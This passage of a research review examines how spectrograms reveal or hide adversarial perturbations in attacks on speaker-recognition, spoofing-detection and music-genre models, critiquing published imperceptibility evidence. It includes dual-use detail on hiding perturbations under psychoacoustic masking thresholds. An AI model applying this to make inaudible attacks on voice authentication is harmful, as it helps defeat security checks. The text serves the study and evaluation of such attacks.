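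The spectrogram contains no phase, because step 4 discards it. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) notes that two signals with different phases can have the same magnitude spectrum. The simplest example is reversing a recording's polarity, which leaves the spectrogram unchanged but gives an SNR of −6 dB.

Overlapping frames constrain the phases indirectly, and software can estimate them from the magnitudes, though the results may be poor. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) rebuilt music from spectrograms in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They kept the original phases for ordinary spectrograms but had to estimate them for mel spectrograms, and found the rebuilt audio very noisy even without an attack.

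librosa can plot phase separately, using a circular colour scale. Reversing the polarity moves every phase by half a cycle, which would change all the colours. But librosa's plot of phase differences between neighbouring frames would look the same as before, because the half cycles cancel.

A spectrogram also cannot show whether people hear the change at a given volume, because its colours are relative to the recording's own peak and look the same at any playback volume. At a perturbation limit of 0.0001, the noise falls below an 80 dB floor and disappears from the picture. The SNR is 54 dB, so if someone plays the speech at 75 dB, the hiss reaches 21 dB, and a person wearing closed headphones in a quiet room might hear it in the pauses.

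People may also be unable to hear a change that is visible on the spectrogram. A constant offset of 0.002, which was silent in the earlier example, appears as a line along the very bottom of librosa's spectrogram, 28 dB below the peak and far brighter than flat noise of the same RMS. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) points out that speaker-recognition systems can pick up sounds above 20,000 Hz, which people can't hear. These sounds would show clearly on a spectrogram of a recording with a high enough sampling rate.

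A spectrogram also can't show whether the noise fools the model, or even whether it is adversarial. Random noise with the same strength in each band and at each moment would look almost the same, though a model can respond to it very differently. Jati and colleagues found that training a speaker classifier on random noise gave it no protection against noise of similar strength computed from its gradients. They trained the classifier on clean speech and on speech with white noise scaled to the attack's limit of 0.002. Its accuracy on clean recordings rose from 94% to 95%, but under FGSM it identified only 17% of speakers, down from 25% without the noise training, and under PGD it still identified none.

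### Plotting the perturbation alone

Two spectrograms are hard to compare mostly because speech dominates both. A spectrogram of the perturbation alone shows its pattern during vowels as well as pauses.

The perturbation's spectrogram needs a fixed colour scale. If the scale is set by the perturbation's own peak, flat noise looks bright at any limit, even 0.0001, because a typical cell is only about 10 dB below the strongest one. If 0 dB is set to the original recording's peak, with the same 80 dB range, the noise appears a quarter of the way up the colour range at a limit of 0.002 and vanishes at 0.0001. It would be useful to print both versions, since the first shows the perturbation's shape and the second shows its strength relative to the speech.

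A software update can change the scale without warning. McFee (2026) explains in *Librosa 1.0* that earlier versions of the library found one peak for a whole array of recordings, while version 1.0 finds a separate peak for each channel. Suppose a researcher stores the original and the perturbation as two channels and converts them to decibels relative to the peak. The perturbation would look faint beside the speech in version 0.11, but the same code in version 1.0 would make it look about as bright as the speech, because each channel would have its own scale. Setting the function's "axes" option to "None" restores the shared peak.

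McFee also describes a common mistake with colour maps. If decibels are measured relative to a magnitude of 1, strong cells have positive values and weak cells have negative ones. Older versions of librosa then used a colour map meant for differences, with a neutral colour in the middle of the range. On an 80 dB scale, that colour would mark cells 40 dB below the peak, a level with no special meaning. The new decibel option always uses a colour map that runs steadily from dark to bright.

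A colour map with a neutral centre is the right choice for another kind of picture, in which each cell shows the attacked recording's level minus the original's. librosa's *Using color effectively* uses such a map for changes in level over time, with grey for no change. A picture of level differences makes a 7 dB rise in a noisy pause easy to see, but it shows only changes in magnitude. If the attacked recording were the original with its polarity reversed, the picture would be blank, even though the perturbation's own spectrogram would be 6 dB stronger than the original's in every cell.

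The difference picture is also unreliable in digital silence, where every original sample is zero. With the 80 dB floor, FGSM at a limit of 0.002 appears to raise the level by 21 dB. Without the floor, the apparent rise is 75 dB, because librosa replaces all magnitudes below 0.00001 with that value before taking logarithms. Neither figure measures how much louder the silence became, since the original had no sound to compare with.

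For a long recording, a graph of the average change at each frequency may be easier to read. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) makes one by averaging the absolute difference between the two spectrograms over time. The graph shows which bands changed but not when, so it can't show that the noise stands out most in the pauses.

### Adding a noise control and a masking threshold

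A third spectrogram, of the original with random noise added at the same RMS as the attack, shows which features are specific to the attack. If the attacked and random-noise versions look alike, the spectrograms show how much noise was added but not why the model fails. If the attacked version has lines or bands that the random-noise version lacks, the perturbation's spectrum isn't flat.

For FGSM, the researcher can easily make the control by shuffling the perturbation's samples into a random order. The maximum change, mean absolute perturbation and RMS stay the same, while the spectrum becomes roughly flat. The researcher should also run the control through the model. If the model recognises the speaker in the shuffled version but not in the attacked one, the arrangement of the changes caused the error, not their size.

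Recent experiments include suitable controls. Xie and colleagues rescaled their white noise separately for each recording, which keeps quiet and loud clips comparable. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* used white noise, the babble of many voices and a single competing speaker alongside PGD, with target SNRs from 0 to 40 dB in steps of 10. Spectrograms of these recordings would show that the same amount of added energy can look like an even haze or like another person's speech.

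None of these pictures accounts for hearing. To include it, the researcher can overlay the speech's masking threshold on the perturbation's spectrogram. Qin and colleagues' procedure computes this threshold for windows of 2,048 samples, which is also librosa's default frame length. The plot could leave cells below the threshold black and colour the others by how far they exceed it.

Subtracting the masking threshold from a perturbation's spectrogram can change which of two perturbations looks stronger. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020) found that perturbations designed around masking were harder to hear even when they had more energy. An ordinary spectrogram would show the less audible perturbation as the stronger one. After the subtraction, most of its energy should disappear because the speech masks it, while flat noise would still show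 in the pauses.

The caption should give the assumed playback level, because the threshold depends on it. A second outline 12 dB below the first would show which parts of the perturbation are safely below the threshold and which are close enough to it to need a listening test. Schwarzer and colleagues used this 12 dB safety margin in most of their experiments.

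## Published spectrogram comparisons of clean and attacked audio

Published figures usually show spectrograms of one recording before and after an attack, and the researchers judge by eye how much the picture has changed. Some researchers claim only that the change is hard to see, while others treat the picture as evidence about what people hear.

### Visible noise at a limit of 0.002

Jati and colleagues printed mel spectrograms of one randomly chosen recording under FGSM, PGD and the version of Carlini-Wagner that measures the largest change to any sample. They report that the noise from FGSM and PGD is visible at a limit of 0.002, where the average SNR in their tests was about 30 dB. At 0.2, the SNR is below −10 dB and the spectrograms look extremely noisy. The Carlini-Wagner noise is almost invisible at 0.002 and 0.02 and somewhat visible at 0.2, where the SNR is 10 dB.

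The figure clearly shows that Carlini-Wagner adds far less noise than FGSM and PGD at the same limit. It can't show which of those two sounds worse, because their SNRs were about the same.

Panels at the same limit also show attacks of very different loudness. FGSM's SNR falls by 20 dB for each tenfold rise in the limit, so it should be about 10 dB at 0.02, and comparing that panel with Carlini-Wagner's at 0.2, which has the same SNR, would be fairer. FGSM's noise is already visible at 30 dB, but Carlini-Wagner's is only somewhat visible even at 10 dB, so Carlini-Wagner may put more of its change where the speech is strong enough to hide it.

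The discussion of the figure leaves out the most interesting limit, 0.0005, where PGD already fooled the network every time. Flat noise at that limit would be about 12 dB weaker than at 0.002, so it might be hard to see in a spectrogram.

One recording is also a small sample, even when researchers choose it at random. In the experiment by Shamsabadi and colleagues, FGSM's PESQ scores varied widely at a single limit. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one clip in six scored below 2.6 and one in six above 3.8, so a figure showing a single clip could make the same attack look crude or harmless, depending on the clip.

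### Invisible in the picture, audible in the music

Koerich and colleagues trained two networks to recognise music genres, one from spectrograms and the other from waveforms, using 1,000 clips in ten genres. They then ran FGSM and BIM on the spectrograms, treating them as images, so they limited the change in spectrogram values rather than in audio samples.

Koerich and colleagues used BIM to cut the first network's accuracy on mel spectrograms from 81.87% to 12.09%. They fed the altered spectrograms directly to the network, so the test required no audio playback. They call the changes visually imperceptible and illustrate this with an original spectrogram and an FGSM perturbation. Because rebuilding audio from mel spectrograms adds noise, they didn't test the waveform network on rebuilt audio.

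They did rebuild audio from ordinary spectrograms, using the original phases. The waveform network's accuracy fell from 77.99% to 27.91% under FGSM and 33.35% under BIM. These are the SNRs of the rebuilt audio:

| Spectrogram | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original phases | above 90 dB | 14.62 dB | 20.19 dB |
| Mel, estimated phases | 8.71 dB | 42.69 dB | 44.21 dB |

Koerich and colleagues warn that the excellent-looking mel figures are misleading. The first column compares rebuilt music with the original recording. The other two columns use music rebuilt from the unattacked spectrogram as the reference, and that reference already contains the noise added by rebuilding. A listener would hear this noise, which is about 34 dB stronger than the noise FGSM adds.

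Four people listened to pairs of original and attacked music through desktop speakers. On average they noticed a difference in every pair, usually describing it as a small background noise. Koerich and colleagues call the result disappointing and conclude that people can distinguish the attacked audio from the original. Yet in their introduction they describe the rebuilt audio as perceptually similar to the original, citing an SNR of about 20 dB. The listening test is small, but it is better evidence of whether people can hear the changes than an SNR threshold is.

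A change can be invisible in a spectrogram and still be large in the sound. If an attack randomly raises or lowers every cell of a spectrogram by 1 dB, the change is too small to notice on an 80 dB scale, but it alters each cell's amplitude by 11 or 12%. If the phases stay the same, the SNR is about 19 dB, or a few decibels higher after the overlapping frames are joined, because their changes partly cancel. Whether people hear a change of that size depends on how well the music masks it.

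### A similar picture with the opposite listening result

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification*, used the same general approach on detectors of fake speech. They ran PGD on the log power spectrum, with ten steps and five random restarts, then rebuilt the audio using the original phases. One detector's equal error rate rose from 3.9% to 93.1%, so it mostly classified real speech as fake and fake speech as real.

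Their figure shows the original, the attacked version and the perturbation for one recording, and they describe the first two as "almost visually indistinguishable". This time listeners couldn't tell them apart either. Five people heard 50 pairs and correctly identified which clip matched a reference 48.4% of the time.

That is 121 correct answers out of 250, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 55% if the answers are independent. By the earlier formula for guessing, people heard the difference in fewer than one trial in ten. This is much stronger evidence than the 36 answers for loud clips in Vadillo and Santana's test, though it comes from only five people.

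Two teams altered spectrograms, found the change invisible and got opposite results when they played the audio. The difference may come partly from how they rebuilt the sound. Liu and colleagues used frames of 1,724 samples and started a new one about every 130 samples, so roughly 13 frames covered each moment. Koerich and colleagues' frames overlapped by half, so only two covered each moment. Rebuilding the sound averages conflicting changes in neighbouring frames, and averaging 13 frames removes more of the conflict than averaging two. The teams also used different material, one speech and the other music.

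This averaging also means that the rebuilt audio generally has a different spectrogram from the altered one used to make it. A figure of the altered spectrogram therefore shows the attacker's intended changes rather than the sound a listener receives. To show that sound, the researcher needs to compute a new spectrogram from the rebuilt audio.

### Two sizes for one perturbation

In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) attacked a speaker recogniser by altering the waveform, using 100-step PGD and a variant of it. They measured the largest change to any audio sample and to any spectrogram value. When each attack had lowered accuracy to 40%, the variant's largest change was 1.25 times PGD's in the waveform but half of PGD's in the spectrogram.

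Neither ranking shows which is easier to hear. The spectrogram measure also gives too much weight to changes in loud speech if it uses power instead of decibels, as Travers and colleagues' formula does. When a perturbation of magnitude D is in phase with speech of magnitude S, the power rises from S² to (S + D)², an increase of 2SD + D². In the earlier example of FGSM at 0.002, the strongest speech cell had a magnitude of 51.2 and the noise about 0.055. The power can rise by 5.6 in that cell but by only 0.003 in a silent one. The largest change is therefore likely to be in a loud vowel, where the speech hides it, while the hiss in the pauses barely affects the measure.

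Travers and colleagues also asked online workers to rate clips as normal or abnormal after a short training session, and kept the answers of 119 people. At a limit of 0.001, the variant changed the spectrogram half as much as PGD did, but people called its clips abnormal only 1.46 percentage points less often. Ratings for both attacks were close to those for clean recordings.

These ratings measure whether a clip seems plausible, not whether it contains audible noise. Even at a limit of 0.1, people called the PGD clips normal 5 percentage points more often than noisy unattacked recordings. Travers and colleagues consider imperceptibility impossible to verify in general, because a test would have to cover every combination of listener, equipment, volume and background noise. Researchers can still test it under stated conditions.

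### A correlation of 0.9733

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plot the mel spectrogram and pitch of one "representative" recording before and after an attack. The attack alters a speech network's internal representation of the recording and uses a vocoder to turn the result back into sound, whereas FGSM, BIM and PGD add noise to the waveform. The two spectrograms have a correlation of 0.9733, which they present as evidence that the attack largely preserves the structure of the speech.

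The claim about structure is reasonable, but the figure appears in an analysis of imperceptibility, which correlation measures poorly. Correlation is high when the same cells are strong in both spectrograms. Here the same person says the same words in both recordings, so the vowels, consonants and pauses line up. Correlation also ignores any constant difference, so a spectrogram with every cell raised by 10 dB still has a correlation of 1 with the original.

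In a rough model, audible noise lowers it only a little. Suppose the levels in a clean spectrogram are spread evenly from −80 to 0 dB, and an attack adds flat noise. The SNRs below are for the invented recording, where noise at −59 dB corresponds to FGSM at a limit of 0.002.

| Noise level | SNR | Cells where the noise is stronger than the speech | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −59 dB | 28 dB | 26% | 0.98 |
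| −50 dB | 19 dB | 38% | 0.96 |
| −40 dB | 9 dB | 50% | 0.91 |

The model leaves out the noise's random variation from cell to cell, which would lower the correlations somewhat. Noise can still mask half the spectrogram and leave a correlation of about 0.9. A value of 0.9733 falls between the first two rows, where a hiss would usually be audible in the pauses. The attacked recording may or may not contain such a hiss; the correlation isn't enough to rule it out. If the spectrograms contained power instead of decibels, the loudest cells would dominate the correlation and raise it further.

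A frame-by-frame comparison would give pauses more weight, because a change in a silent frame can count as much as one in a vowel. Shamsabadi and colleagues trained their attack with such a measure, which compares a set of hearing-based features in each frame and adds up the differences.

Liao and colleagues have better evidence from a listening test, in which ten volunteers judged 86% of pairs indistinguishable. The test apparently included no identical pairs, so we don't know how often the volunteers would have reported a difference where there was none. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, people called 85% of identical pairs identical, so 86% could mean that the attack was almost inaudible. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that automatic measures alone can't fully describe imperceptibility, and they call for larger listening studies.

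### Why print spectrograms at all?

Spectrograms are easy to make, need no volunteer listeners and can be printed in the paper itself, while sound examples are often on a separate website. A reader can spot a click or a buzz in a spectrogram in seconds, and then knows which part of the recording to listen to.

Published spectrogram comparisons are especially useful for catching an attack that is much louder than it should be. In the 2026 test of synthetic-speech detectors, the SNR reported for FGSM implied noise about nine times the larger of the listed limits. If the speech peaked at the same level as in the invented recording, flat noise that strong would be about 30 dB below the peak, while noise at the limit would be about 50 dB below it. That 20 dB difference is a quarter of an 80 dB colour range. A reader who knew what noise at the stated limit should look like could notice the mismatch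 without the code or the audio.

Noise that fills every pause in a spectrogram is strong evidence that the attack changed the audio a lot. A clean-looking spectrogram is weaker evidence that the change was small, because the display floor, the frequency axis or a loud recording may hide the noise.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) includes a more informative kind of figure, which shows the original audio, the attacked audio, the difference between them, and the hearing thresholds calculated with the masking model used in MP3 compression. Readers can check where the audio changed and whether the music or speech should mask the change. The thresholds assume that the strongest spectrogram cell in the recording plays at 95 dB.

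The other figures would each need different additions:

| Study | What the evidence leaves open | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues | Whether a successful attack can be invisible, and how the attacks compare at equal strength | A panel at 0.0005, panels matched by SNR, and a quiet and a loud recording |
| Koerich and colleagues | What the rebuilt music looks like | A spectrogram computed from the rebuilt audio, with its SNR and a scale in decibels |
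| Liu and colleagues (2019) | Whether the pictured clip is typical of the clips people heard | That clip's SNR and listening score, and a spectrogram of the rebuilt audio |
| Travers and colleagues | Where in the spectrogram the largest change occurs | Spectrograms of both perturbations on one fixed scale, with the pauses marked |
| Liao and colleagues | How much noise would give the same correlation, and how much the vocoder contributes | Correlations for all test clips, for added white noise, and for speech passed through the vocoder without an attack |

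Some of this information fits in a single number. *TransferBreaker* supports its description of a steady hiss by reporting that, over the whole test set, the standard deviation of the energy across frames averages 5% of the mean. A spectrogram of one clip couldn't cover the whole set.
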